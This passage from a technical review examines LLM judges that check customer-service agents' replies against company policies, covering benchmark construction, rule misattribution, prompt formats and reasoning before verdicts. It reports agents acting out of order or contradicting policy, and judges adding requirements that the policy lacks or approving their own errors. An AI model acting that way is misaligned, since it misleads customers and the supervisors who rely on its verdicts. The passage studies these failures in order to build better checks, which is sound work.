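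The other human checks went better, with agreement on 97 of 100 items for the content judge and 95 of 100 for the models that check whether a message follows its rule. But neither check shows that a message breaks the original rule. The best evidence that the labels are correct comes from the judges under test. Gemini 3 Pro marked 91% to 95% of the supposed violations as violations, depending on the industry, and correctly marked about nine in ten compliant turns as compliant. It could hardly have done both if a large share of the supposed violations did not break the original rule.

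Some of the compliant labels are doubtful too, because an altered rule can affect later turns. In one healthcare call, an altered rule made the agent announce that all upload links would go to "this call channel". Later, an unaltered rule required the agent to say that a link would go to the caller's selected channel, and the agent again said "this call channel". GPT-5 marked this later message as a violation, but the test labels it compliant. Yang and colleagues treat GPT-5's verdict as a misunderstanding, since the earlier message had settled the channel. The verdict is at least defensible, though, because GPT-5 had only the original policy, under which the caller should have had a choice.

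Keeping only violations that the compliance judge missed also makes the test harder than ordinary work. A contact centre's real violations would include blatant ones, such as quoting the wrong refund period, but the filter removes any that this judge caught. A judge's detection rate on CompliBench therefore probably understates how many ordinary violations it would catch. The simulated customers also steer conversations towards the altered rules, so roughly three in ten of the scored agent turns are violations, surely more than a competent contact centre produces.

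Building tests from a model's failures has known drawbacks. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that this kind of filtering does not ensure a valid test and can remove whole skills that the filtering model has already mastered. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that stronger filtering models left fewer items on two of four language tests, with no such pattern on the other two. In CompliBench, a judge from the same family as the compliance judge could be at a disadvantage, because it may share the weaknesses used to build the test.

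Wrong labels can change which judge ranks first when scores are close. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a study of ten standard test sets, found that slightly more label errors would have made the wrong model look best. A gap of two or three points between judges on CompliBench is therefore a weak reason to choose one over the other. It is also unfair to compare a judge's score on CompliBench with its score on TOD-ProcBench, because TOD-ProcBench keeps easy violations as well as hard ones.

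### Policies that do not settle the label

Both test sets give each response one label, which assumes that the policy allows only one. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) examined this assumption in τ²-bench. Before looking at any agent's behaviour, Cao checked whether each clause of the airline and retail policies covered the situation, dealt with borderline cases and was consistent with other clauses, and whether it relied on anything unstated. Cao found 15 gaps in the airline policy and two in the retail policy.

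One airline clause forbids changes to basic economy flights, and another lets every passenger change cabin. The policy doesn't specify whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on a gap like this. Three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3) succeeded in 37% of their attempts at those seven tasks and 51% of their attempts at the others. GPT-5 was the strongest of the three on the other tasks, but its success rate fell the most on these seven, by 32 percentage points. If the seven tasks had simply been harder, the strongest model's success rate should have fallen the least.

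The successor test, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the airline tasks, including all seven, but did not change the policy's wording. One revised task now allows the upgrade trick and another forbids it, under the same clause. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both.

The gaps in the retail policy did no harm because the retailer's software refused the disputed actions however the agent interpreted the policy. A language model that judges messages doesn't have that safeguard. In CompliBench, two models checked the guidelines for overlaps and contradictions before the calls began, but a policy can pass that check and still not cover the case at hand.

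### Steps in the wrong order

Neither test set has a separate score for order violations. Ghazarian and colleagues report one accuracy for all three alterations together, and splitting it by alteration would not isolate order violations, because more than one alteration produces them. The subscription reply is classed as an action from another branch, although its main fault is that it comes before the identity check. The phone-number reply has the same fault but was made by a different alteration.

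CompliBench probably contains few order violations. The variants change what a rule requires, such as which details to collect or where to send the caller, but the model that selects the next rule still follows the workflow's normal order. To isolate the effect of order, researchers could take a compliant message from later in a conversation and present it too early, with its wording unchanged. A judge could then reject it only because of its timing.

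## Finding the policy step that applies

A judge must work out how far the conversation has progressed before it can reject a response for its timing. Most other verdicts also require this, because the judge has to find the policy step that applies before it can compare the response with that step.

TOD-ProcBench has a policy for customers whose confirmation email shows the wrong quantity. The agent takes the customer's name and order ID, verifies their identity and checks how many items they ordered. If the email was wrong, the agent gives the correct quantity and, if the order has shipped, checks where it is. If the parcel has arrived, the agent starts a return for the extra items. If it hasn't, the agent asks the customer to get in touch again after delivery. If the email was right, the agent explains the extra items and starts a return where one is due.

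Suppose a customer writes that her email lists three pairs of jeans when she ordered two. The agent has verified her identity, confirmed that the email was wrong and told her so, and a system entry records that the parcel is still on its way. The agent now writes, "I'll start a return for the extra pair." The judge has four questions to answer:

1. Which request is this? The customer is asking about a wrong quantity, so the policy for returning clothes in the wrong size doesn't apply, although it also leads to a return.
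2. Which branch applies? The email was wrong, and the order has shipped but not arrived.
3. Which steps are done? The agent has completed everything up to the check on the parcel.
4. What comes next? The agent should ask her to get in touch after delivery.

The reply therefore violates the policy. But returns appear in both main branches of this policy, so a judge that wrongly treats the parcel as having arrived, or the email as correct, will mark the reply as compliant. Such a mistake doesn't always change the verdict, because many messages would comply with the policy, or violate it, whichever step the judge applies.

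### Choosing the policy and the next action

Ghazarian and colleagues tested part of this work without asking for a verdict. They used six models released between June 2024 and April 2025 and the 6,953 partial conversations from ABCD. With each conversation, the model received all 55 policies and a list of ABCD's 30 actions, describing when each applies. An extra "empty" action covered cases where the agent had nothing left to do. After seeing three worked examples, the model had to name the relevant policy and the agent's next action.

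| Model | Right policy | Right policy and action | Right action when the policy was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 39% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% | 31% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 73% | 33% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 71% | 32% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 22% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 14% | 58% |

The last column is the third divided by the second, and each row uses the policy format that worked best for that model. Even with the right policy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the right action less than half the time. Letting it name two policies raised its scores only to 89% and 43%.

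These results make judges look worse than they are. The models had to choose between actions whose descriptions overlap, as Ghazarian and colleagues acknowledge. "Verify-identity" applies when a customer gives an account ID, email address or phone number. "Validate-purchase" applies when they give an order ID or account ID, and "enter-details" applies when they give a PIN, address, email address or order ID that the agent asked for. All three can apply when a customer gives an account ID and an email address. The descriptions of "search-faq" and "select-faq" are almost the same.

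The correct answers are also partly guesswork. ABCD records which buttons the agent clicked, and Ghazarian and colleagues worked out which of those actions the agent's messages had already covered. They took the first remaining action as the correct answer. In one of their examples, a customer is waiting for an order. The agent asks for his name, account ID and order ID, and then for his username and email address. Once he has given them all, the correct answer is "validate-purchase", because the agent had already clicked the button for verifying his identity. But the model's copy of the conversation leaves out the system entries that record the clicks, and "verify-identity" fits an email address better based on the descriptions alone.

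The prompt was also a problem. It instructed the model to pick the action by comparing the last exchange with the 30 descriptions, which didn't require using the policy it had just found or tracking the completed steps. The 39% is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can follow a conversation through a policy.

It is unclear how much of the gap comes from these flaws, since the published results don't show which actions the models confused. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given the right policy and wrote the next response itself, it complied 95% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also judged those responses, so it may have approved its own mistakes, but a model that usually misidentified the current step would probably not have scored so high. A compliance judge's task is also easier in one respect, because it only has to decide whether a message is acceptable, not predict which button the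 retailer would click. But it does need the system entries, because they may be the only evidence that the agent has completed a step.

The smaller models did much better late in a conversation. Qwen3-14B got both answers right in 16% of cases in the first third and 53% in the last, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed between 38% and 42% throughout. Ghazarian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra information in a longer conversation. Another possible reason is that "empty" is more often the correct answer near the end, and it is easy to recognise when a customer says goodbye.

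### Three ways to write the same policy

The policies in TOD-ProcBench have up to four levels of nested conditions. Ghazarian and colleagues wrote each policy in three formats to test whether this nesting confuses models. In the nested if-then format, for example, the instruction to get in touch after delivery is indented under three conditions: the quantity was in dispute, the email was wrong, and the order has shipped. The flattened if-then format repeats all the conditions, joined by "AND", before each group of actions, so a reader can understand the group without looking further up. The third format puts the flattened version into JSON, with one list of conditions and one of actions.

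The format made almost no difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose combined score for policy and action stayed within one percentage point. It mattered more for other models. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with nested policies, 25% with JSON and 21% with flattened ones, and scores for the June 2024 version and Qwen3-14B also varied by 10 to 11 points. Most of that variation disappeared when the models could name two policies, so they probably still understood the flattened policies but had trouble choosing one.

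Format mattered less for compliance verdicts, changing each model's accuracy by less than four points. Most models did slightly better with nested policies, so a company has little reason to rewrite its policies for a judge. But a flattened policy is more practical if the judge is given only part of it, because each extract keeps its conditions.

### Matching a message to the wrong rule

In CompliBench, the judge already has the policy for the right request but must still name the rule that governs each agent turn. Yang and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's errors by hand and found that misattribution was the most common.

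| Turns | Errors reviewed | Misattributions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 208 | 119 | 57.2% |
| Violating | 256 | 180 | 70.3% |

The remaining errors were attributed to other causes, such as reading a rule too strictly or accepting a substitute for the required action. The share of misattributions on violating turns ranged from 55% for airlines to 86% for insurance. GPT-5 often confused rules that had similar wording or triggers.

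The two percentages measure different things. On a compliant turn, naming the wrong rule counts as an error even if the verdict is right. In one insurance call, the caller asks for a human agent and the agent starts the transfer. When the caller says thank you, the agent thanks them for calling, reminds them that a human agent will be there shortly, and says goodbye. The rule that applies is the last step of the workflow, which is to end the call politely. GPT-5 instead matched the message to the rule about requests for a human agent and found it compliant because the goodbye did not delay the transfer. The verdict was correct, so a company that only wanted a yes or no would not have noticed the error. But if the agent had been rude, the same match could have led GPT-5 to pass the message, since the transfer rule is about connecting the caller.

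Misattribution is more harmful on violating turns, because a violating message often does something that the policy requires at another point. When Albert Sanders's agent asks for the new phone number before verifying his identity, the question matches a later step almost word for word. A judge that looks for the step most like the message will choose that later step and pass the message because it does what the step requires. Yang and colleagues describe this pattern in GPT-5's errors.

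The review doesn't establish how many violations GPT-5 missed in this way. It covered 256 errors, but GPT-5's detection rates imply that the model missed about 160 of the test's 830 violations in an average run. The review may have combined errors from several of the four runs, or included violations that GPT-5 detected but attributed to the wrong rule.

The judge can avoid this by working out the expected step from the conversation before comparing the message with it. The human annotators in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of judges on τ²-bench, worked in a similar order. They checked what the policy permits, then whether the preconditions were met, and finally what the agent had done.

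Ghazarian and colleagues compared two prompts that differ in this way. With the first, the judge starts from the next action the policy prescribes. With the second, the judge writes down the rule that the response seems to follow and then looks for that rule in the policy. For the question about Sanders's new number, a judge using the second prompt would write something like "get the new phone number from the customer", find it in the policy and answer yes.

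The second prompt did worse with five of the six models. Accuracy fell from 76% to 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 73% to 56% for Llama 3.3 70B, while the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 68% with both. Some of the loss may come from having to write a rule, which the first prompt doesn't require.

### Giving the judge only the relevant section

If a judge confuses similar rules, one remedy is to remove the rules that don't apply. Laskar and colleagues went further and gave their judge a reference action for each turn, so it didn't have to find the policy step itself. The judge could also accept safe equivalents of that action. A company checking live messages has no reference actions, so it would need another model to choose the policy section or the action.

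Giving the judge some of the policy is better than giving it none. In *DialFork*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models find the first turn at which a simulated agent departed from its workflow, for example by skipping a step or switching to a different task. The models' answers were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.5 turns without the workflow and 1.8 to 2.6 turns with it. But the models also flagged more compliant conversations when they had the workflow. The share rose from 18% to 21% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 20% to 82% for GPT-OSS-20B. The prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped the models tell a harmless variation from a departure.

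A judge may need only a short extract of the policy. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges that check answers against source material, and the judge found 98% as many errors with the most relevant 11% of the source as with all of it. A plausible but wrong document raised false positives per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. The sources were not customer-service policies, but the wrong section of a policy could mislead a judge in the same way.

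Choosing the right section automatically is not easy. *SAGE* (Khoury, Lin and Mishra, 2026), a Microsoft study of automatic checks on service conversations, tested how well a small text-matching model could pick the right workflow out of 37. The model's first choice was right 48% of the time, but the right workflow was among its top eight 89% of the time. A company could therefore give the judge several candidates instead of one. Choosing the wrong workflow hardly affected the accuracy of SAGE's own checks, probably because many of the faults they look for, such as recording a detail the customer never gave, are faults in any workflow.

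The extract can also be too short. In the phone-number case, the section that TOD-ProcBench's pipeline selected ends when the agent asks for the current number. It leaves out the identity check that comes next, so a judge given only that section might reject a request for the zip code as not in the policy. Giving the judge the whole policy for the customer's type of request is safer than giving it a few lines.

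### Making the judge cite a rule

Numbering the policy's items and requiring the judge to cite one makes its verdicts easier to check. If the judge cites the transfer rule when judging a goodbye, for example, a supervisor can see what went wrong. But there is little evidence that requiring a citation prevents misattribution. The judges in CompliBench had to name a rule for every turn, and GPT-5 still made the errors described above.

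In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) gave every policy item an ID and had judges list the items that a customer's planned requests would violate. On 50 test scenarios, the number of violations listed by GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash correlated moderately to strongly with a human annotator's count (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.67). These correlations compare only counts, so they don't show whether the models and the annotator identified the same items. The study also judged scenarios rather than agents' replies, and did not test the prompt without IDs.

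A checklist demands more of the judge than a citation does. The judge that Yu and colleagues used for CXBench received a list of requirements for each task. For each requirement it assessed, it had to give the rule's ID, a pass or fail, the relevant event in the conversation and the evidence. Because the judge gives a separate verdict on each requirement, it can't base its verdict on the whole policy on one rule that matches well. However, someone has to write the checklist for the situation, which means finding many of the applicable rules in advance.

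SAGE automates that step by turning each workflow into narrow questions, such as whether the agent confirmed a booking while a required detail was missing. It answers most of them with fixed rules and small language models. On conversations with four kinds of planted fault, SAGE had an F1 score of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the best judge based on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed faults and false alarms. SAGE had an advantage on this test because some of its rules mirror the way Khoury and colleagues planted the faults. When scored against the verdicts of two human annotators, the best GPT-4.1 judge did better, with 0.90 to SAGE's 0.83, mostly because the annotators rarely objected to one of the four kinds of fault.

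### Making the judge list the completed steps

A list of completed steps should help the judge keep its place in the policy, but the closest tests have had mixed results. Khoury and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a record of the details collected before and after each turn. With the record, GPT-4.1's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.83 on bookings where the only planted fault was a detail the customer had never given. The record raised F1 by 0.07 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on a different set of conversations. The first test was a poor way to measure whether a list of steps helps, since a judge can spot an invented detail without knowing which steps are done.

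Two other studies tested models that take part in conversations instead of judging them. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), an accurate checklist in the prompt did not keep two open-weight agents on track when users skipped or repeated steps. Reasoning at every turn solved the problem only for a frontier agent. Software can instead store the conversation's position in a workflow graph and block steps that aren't yet allowed.

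*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) shows that a badly designed list can make a simulated customer perform worse. The customer had several options to try in order, such as five car models for a taxi, and was supposed to stop at the first success. One version kept a list of the options it had tried but didn't record whether the last attempt had worked. In 252 of 500 runs, it booked a taxi and then kept asking for the remaining cars. It scored 35%, compared with 73% for the baseline and 93% for a version that also reasoned about its progress.

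A compliance judge could make the same mistake if its list records only what the agent has asked. The entry "Asked Albert for his zip code and email address" doesn't show that he gave them or that they matched the account. The list should record the result of each step, with the message or system entry that proves it.

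## Asking for reasons before the verdict

A judge can write down several things before it answers, including a list of completed steps. A reason-then-verdict prompt makes the judge write its reasoning before its yes or no. Both prompts in TOD-ProcBench work this way.

### The main prompt in TOD-ProcBench

Ghazarian and colleagues call their main prompt Approach 1. It contains, in order:

1. a description of the three inputs (conversation, response and policy), each in its own tags;
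2. an instruction to work out which part of the policy the conversation has reached and what the next action is;
3. the strict next-step rule, under which the judge must reject a response that is "not exactly the next step";
4. a worked example with a model answer;
5. the format of the answer, which is a field for the reason followed by a field for "yes" or "no".

In the worked example, Joseph Banter ordered boots five days ago and wonders whether the parcel is lost. The policy always requires the agent first to get his name, username, email address and order ID, and to check how long he has been waiting. The agent has done both. If the wait is under seven days, the agent must then explain that orders can take up to seven days and ask for patience. If it is seven days or more, the agent must apologise and resend the order.

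Five days is less than seven, so the agent must give Banter the explanation. The agent takes roughly the right step but gives the wrong number, writing that the company typically waits three weeks before taking that kind of action. If Banter believes this, he will wait two weeks longer than the policy requires before asking for a replacement.

The example answer in the prompt is much shorter than this. It states that the response gives three weeks where the policy gives seven days, then concludes that the response does not comply. It does not state which steps are done or which comes next, although the instructions ask for both. Since language models tend to imitate the examples in their prompts, this one may encourage the judge to look for mismatched details without working out where the conversation stands in the policy. The published prompt also has no example of a step taken too early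 or of a compliant response. Because the only example is a "no", a judge might lean towards rejecting responses.

### Why the order of the fields matters

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on everything written so far. Let x be the material the model reads, r its reason and v its verdict. If the reason comes first, the model draws r from P(r | x) and then v from P(v | x, r). If the verdict comes first, it draws v from P(v | x) and then r from P(r | x, v). In the second case the reason cannot influence the verdict, because the verdict is already written. A model that has just written "yes" will usually go on to justify it.

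Writing the reason first also lets the model do more computation before it gives a verdict. To answer the Banter case immediately, a judge has to find the right branch, compare five days with seven, and compare three weeks with seven days, all before producing its first token. If it writes these steps out, it can use each result in the next step. But it can also use a wrong result. A judge that mistakenly writes "the customer has waited more than a week" will go on to look for an apology and a new shipment.

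Reasoning models such as GPT-5 generate reasoning before their visible answer, so even a verdict at the top of that answer comes after some reasoning. The order of the visible fields should therefore matter much less for them than for a model like GPT-4o, which starts on the answer straight away.

### Whether reasons improve verdicts

Ghazarian and colleagues asked for reasoning in every run of TOD-ProcBench, so their results cannot show how much the reason field helps. The available comparisons of judging with and without reasoning come from other kinds of judging tasks.

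*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) has the most direct test of whether asking for reasons first helps. In its main experiments, the judges explained their reasoning before giving a verdict. In a follow-up, they were told to give only the verdict, and most became less consistent. On the harder comparisons, weaker models declined most (Qwen3-30B did 52% worse), while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved. On the easier comparisons, many strong models got worse too.

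A company also wants its judge to be accurate, and a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be consistent but often wrong. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) concludes that judges do better when they reason explicitly, but it also has them choose between two answers, which doesn't require following a policy.

By contrast, a newer study found that lowering judges' reasoning effort from medium to low made no difference to their accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, mark Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average.

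This result is weak evidence about compliance judging, because the judges were given the correct answer and only had to compare two answers. A compliance judge must first work out what the right response would be. The labels also came mostly from the judges' own votes. All 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed on 429 of the questions, so each was right on those by definition. Any effect of reasoning could appear only in the other 171.

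The same study shows why accuracy alone can mislead. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. More detailed prompts rarely changed accuracy but lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points. The most detailed prompt included a step-by-step procedure, but it also added examples and marking principles, so the procedure may not be the cause. A company that adds a reason field should check whether false acceptances and false alarms have changed, even if accuracy hasn't.

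Evidence from a task closer to compliance favours reasoning. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 models explain why a rule system had denied a request, such as an application for public housing. An explanation counted as valid if changing the facts it cited could reverse the denial. Four open models were tested both with and without hidden reasoning. For denials with several causes, 40% to 77% of their explanations were valid without it, and 89% to 99% were valid with it. The models were explaining decisions they had not made, but they had to check a case against a whole set of rules, as a compliance judge does.

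A written reason therefore probably helps a judge that has no hidden reasoning, particularly a small one, and may add little accuracy to one that has it. With a reasoning model, a company could put the verdict first in the visible output, and send or hold the agent's response while the judge is still writing its explanation. The company could easily test the effect of the written reason by running the judge on the same labelled responses with the reason before the verdict, after it, and left out.

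### Whether the reason explains the verdict

A judge can write a reason before its verdict without basing the verdict on that reason. The input x may already make "yes" likely, in which case P(v | x, r), the probability of verdict v, hardly changes with the reason r. One way to test for this is to replace the judge's reason with an argument for the opposite verdict and see whether the verdict changes. Neither TOD-ProcBench nor CompliBench includes such a test.

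CompliBench shows that a verdict can be right when its reason is wrong. GPT-5 correctly passed an agent's polite goodbye but cited the rule about transfers. GPT-5's logic could also be faulty. Yang and colleagues describe a caller who wanted to cancel a car insurance policy "effective today". The guideline required the agent to record a specific calendar date, and the agent recorded June 15, 2024. GPT-5 called this a violation because the date was "arbitrary" and not the "today" the caller had requested.

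Yang and colleagues point out that June 15 was the day of the call, so GPT-5 had contradicted itself. But the part of the call they publish doesn't give the date, and GPT-5 may have had no way of knowing it. If so, the fault lay in the judge's input. A supervisor could notice and investigate that possibility from the written reason, but not from a bare "violation".

Yang and colleagues attribute 25 of the 208 errors they reviewed on compliant turns to faulty chains of reasoning, but only 1 of the 256 on violating turns. When GPT-5's reasoning failed, it tended to add requirements, typically by inventing a dependency between steps, such as requiring the customer to say yes explicitly before the agent moved on.

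A reason can also be true but incomplete. In one of Arunkumar V's cases, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact disqualifies them. Gemma 4 12B's explanation included only the assets, so a family that followed it would reduce their assets below the limit, reapply and be turned down again because of the home.

A denial can have several causes, each a set of facts that is enough for a denial by itself. Acting on an explanation can succeed only if the explanation cites at least one changeable fact from every set. Among 17,859 explanations that covered at least one cause in full, 37% failed this condition.

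A company faces the same problem if it sends a rejected response back to the agent model with the judge's reason attached. In the Banter case, the only fault listed in the model answer is the three weeks. An agent that changed "three weeks" to "seven days" would still not have asked for patience, which the policy requires. The judge should therefore list every fault it finds. In Arunkumar V's tests, asking for every rule behind a denial helped all the open models that had room to improve.

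What a reviewer notices also depends on the question asked. When judge models were asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they approved nearly all the explanations, including the incomplete ones. A strong judge did notice the gaps when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Someone reviewing a compliance judge's reasons could similarly ask whether the response would comply once the agent had fixed the stated fault.

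### Writing down the rule that the response follows

In Approach 2, Ghazarian and colleagues' other prompt, the judge writes down the rule that the response seems to follow and then looks for it in the policy. In the model answer for Banter, the rule is that if the wait is less than three weeks, the agent should explain that orders can take up to three weeks and ask for patience. The policy has no such rule, so the verdict is "no".

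In practice, the idea mostly lowered accuracy. It is still a reasonable way to catch wrong details, because it puts the response in the same form as the policy, which makes it easy to compare "three weeks" with "7 days". The table gives the results for English conversations and nested policies. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Approach 1 | Approach 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.1% | 73.0% |
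| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.8% | 56.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 72.2% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.5% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.7% | 56.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 68.5% | 68.5% |

Even the best result is only about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. All six models date from June 2024 to April 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

Ghazarian and colleagues write that every model did worse with Approach 2, but the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better by about three responses out of 3,964, which is effectively a tie. Even that model lost between 1.6 and 2 points with Approach 2 when the policies were in either flattened format.

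The judge can make a mistake in the extra step, and the model answer contains one. The agent never asked Banter for patience, but the rule that the judge supposedly derived from the response includes asking for it, which comes from the policy. If the agent had given the right number of days but still not asked for patience, the same mistake would have made the rule match the policy and hidden the omission.

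Approach 2 can also reject good responses. For example, the agent may need to ask a question about a missing item that the policy for missing orders leaves out. A judge that writes this question down as a rule and looks for it in the policy won't find it. Approach 2 also omits the other prompt's strict next-step rule, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed only to having the judge write down a rule.

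A rough calculation shows how many of the written rules would have to be useless to explain the results. Let a be the share of written rules that describe the response well, and b the judge's accuracy when it has a good description. If a bad description reduces the judge to guessing, its overall accuracy is ab + (1 − a)/2. If we take b from Approach 1, about one written rule in eight would have to be useless to produce Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result. For Llama 3.3 70B it would be seven in ten, which is hard to believe of a model that otherwise judged fairly well.

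Llama probably made a more systematic error, such as answering "no" whenever the wording differed from the policy's. The format may also have contributed, because Approach 2 nests one tagged field inside another. When Ghazarian and colleagues had the models write their own responses, some of the smaller models often didn't follow the required format, and only 14% of Llama's English responses counted as compliant.

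For most models, the language of the conversation affected accuracy less than the choice of prompt did. Ghazarian and colleagues translated the conversations into six languages and left the policies in English. With Approach 1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 74.1% in Chinese to 76.1% in English, and Qwen3-14B's varied by less than two points. Llama 3.3 70B was the main exception, falling from 72.8% in English to 62.7% in Arabic and 64.1% in Hindi. A company with English policies could therefore use a strong judge on conversations in other languages. However, a language model produced these translations, and real customers' spelling and slang may be harder for the judge to follow.

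### Checking the policy rule by rule

A prompt can make the judge label every rule in the policy instead of asking for free-form reasoning. Choubey and colleagues used this kind of prompt to check whether finished ABCD conversations followed their workflows. GPT-4o labelled each rule "followed", "not applicable" or "not followed", and added an explanation.

Policies with branches need a "not applicable" label. If a returns policy has separate rules for gold, silver, bronze and guest members, three of the four sets won't apply to any given customer. In ABCD, GPT-4o labelled 57% of the rules not applicable, 39% followed and 4% not followed. By these labels, about one in eleven applicable rules was broken, and 29% of the conversations had at least one broken rule. Choubey and colleagues do not report how often the labels were right.

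Their format puts each label before its explanation. GPT-4o has no hidden reasoning, so an explanation could not affect its own label, though it could affect later ones. Swapping the two fields would require no extra output.

The three labels suit finished conversations, but a judge of a single response needs at least two more. When Albert Sanders has given only his name, the agent has not yet verified his identity. A judge limited to Choubey and colleagues' labels might mark that step "not followed" even if the next response is good. The table adds "already done" and "outstanding" and applies the labels to the two replies from the phone-number case.

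| Policy step | Agent asks for the current number | Agent asks for the new number |
|---|---|---|
| Get the name and open the account | Already done | Already done |
| Get the current number | Followed | Outstanding |
| Verify the customer's identity | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| If verified, take the new number | Not applicable | Not followed |
| If not verified, refuse politely | Not applicable | Not applicable |

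The violation shows up in the fourth row, because the agent has acted on a step whose condition does not yet hold.

More labels also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly marks a rule "not followed" 1% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will reject 18% of fully compliant responses under a policy with 20 rules. Choubey and colleagues' results show the same accumulation on a smaller scale. In conversations that a language model had written to follow the workflows, GPT-4o marked only 0.2% of the rules "not followed", but 2.7% of the conversations had at least one rule marked this way.

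Choubey and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o not to penalise an agent for skipping a question that the customer had already answered. This instruction might have prevented GPT-5's mistake in the insurance call, where it judged that the agent should ask about email or text message even though the caller had already asked for an email. Approach 1 has no such instruction, and its strict next-step rule may make the judge more likely to penalise these skips.

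Min and colleagues gave a similar instruction to their human annotators in 2023, telling them not to penalise agents for steps already completed. Their prompt for the language-model judge omitted this instruction and asked only for a 1 or 0. The annotators and the model were therefore judging by different standards, and some of their disagreements may reflect the instructions more than the model's ability.

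To apply a clause like this, the judge needs an accurate record of what has been done. Cresta says it turns each requirement into a yes-or-no question about the transcript, with any condition written in. One such question is whether an agent faced with a billing dispute offered a transfer to a billing specialist. A question this precise is easier to answer consistently than whether the agent was helpful. But a "yes" may mean either that the agent made the offer or that there was no dispute, so pass rates can look high because a requirement seldom applies.

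In a test of a loan-servicing agent, Cresta's judge had to decide whether the agent had withheld pay-off amounts from callers it had not yet authenticated. The agent passed 94% of the time. When the team also checked that the agent had used the authentication tool before looking up the account, the combined pass rate fell to 71%. The judge had been inferring from the conversation that callers were authenticated. Asking it for reasons would probably have led it to write down the same inference, because the evidence it needed was in the record of tool calls.

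## Accepting a response with the wrong content

Even a judge that has all the evidence it needs, as Cresta's did not, can pass a violation as compliant, which is a false acceptance. Often the agent has reached the right part of the policy but gets the content wrong, in one of five ways:

- **Changed number:** the agent gives a different deadline, amount or limit from the policy's.
- **Denied entitlement:** the agent refuses something the policy grants.
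- **Action from another branch:** the agent applies a rule meant for other customers, such as removing a fee for a guest when only gold and silver members qualify.
- **Missing element:** the agent leaves out part of what is due.
- **Similar but different action:** the agent does something that resembles the required action, such as taking down a complaint instead of transferring the caller.

In Ghazarian and colleagues' example of a denied entitlement, the agent tells a gold member returning a jacket that gold members don't have unlimited returns. The reply mentions gold membership, unlimited returns and the return policy, so it uses most of the same words as the rule it contradicts. A judge that relied on similarity to the rule's wording would probably accept it.

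The mistake in their example of a changed number is harder to spot. For a missing order, the agent gives 11 business days after shipping (at least 15 calendar days) instead of the policy's 7 days. The agent then invites the customer to write again after 11 days. Either way, she waits too long for a replacement. Both 7 days and 11 business days are plausible for a retailer, so the judge can find the mistake only by comparing the reply with the policy.

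### What ComplianceScorer learned

ComplianceScorer, the small model that Min and colleagues built in 2023 to rate agents, had no training on errors like these. Each training example consisted of an action name p, a block of conversation b₁ that carried out that action, and a block b₂ that carried out a different one. Training adjusted the scoring function r to reduce

−log σ(r(p, b₁) − r(p, b₂)),

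where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the matching block outscores the mismatched one.

A model can do this well just by recognising topics. For example, agents ask for zip codes and account IDs when verifying an identity, and talk about money when giving refunds. Every mismatched block came from a different action, so the model never had to tell a correct refund from an incorrect one. Min and colleagues also gave it neither the policy nor the earlier conversation. They left out the conversation so that the model would focus on the block and so that mismatched examples would be easy to make.

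Ghazarian and colleagues show the consequence with a customer who asks about an unexplained fee. He is a guest member, and the policy doesn't let guests have such fees removed, whether or not the company made a mistake. ComplianceScorer rated three possible replies:

| Reply | Complies? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The fee was not a mistake, and the agent cannot remove it | Yes | 0.85 |
| The agent will be able to remove the fee | No | 0.86 |
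| The fee was a mistake, and the agent will remove it | No | 0.88 |

All three replies concern the same action, updating the order, and the scorer rated them almost equally. The refusal scored lowest, so any pass mark low enough for it to pass would also let the other two through. Even the refusal is incomplete if the fee was not a mistake, because the policy then also requires the agent to explain what the fee was for.

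Min and colleagues compared the scorer with human annotators, who had the full policy and rated each output 0 or 1. The table gives the average ratings and the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relation.

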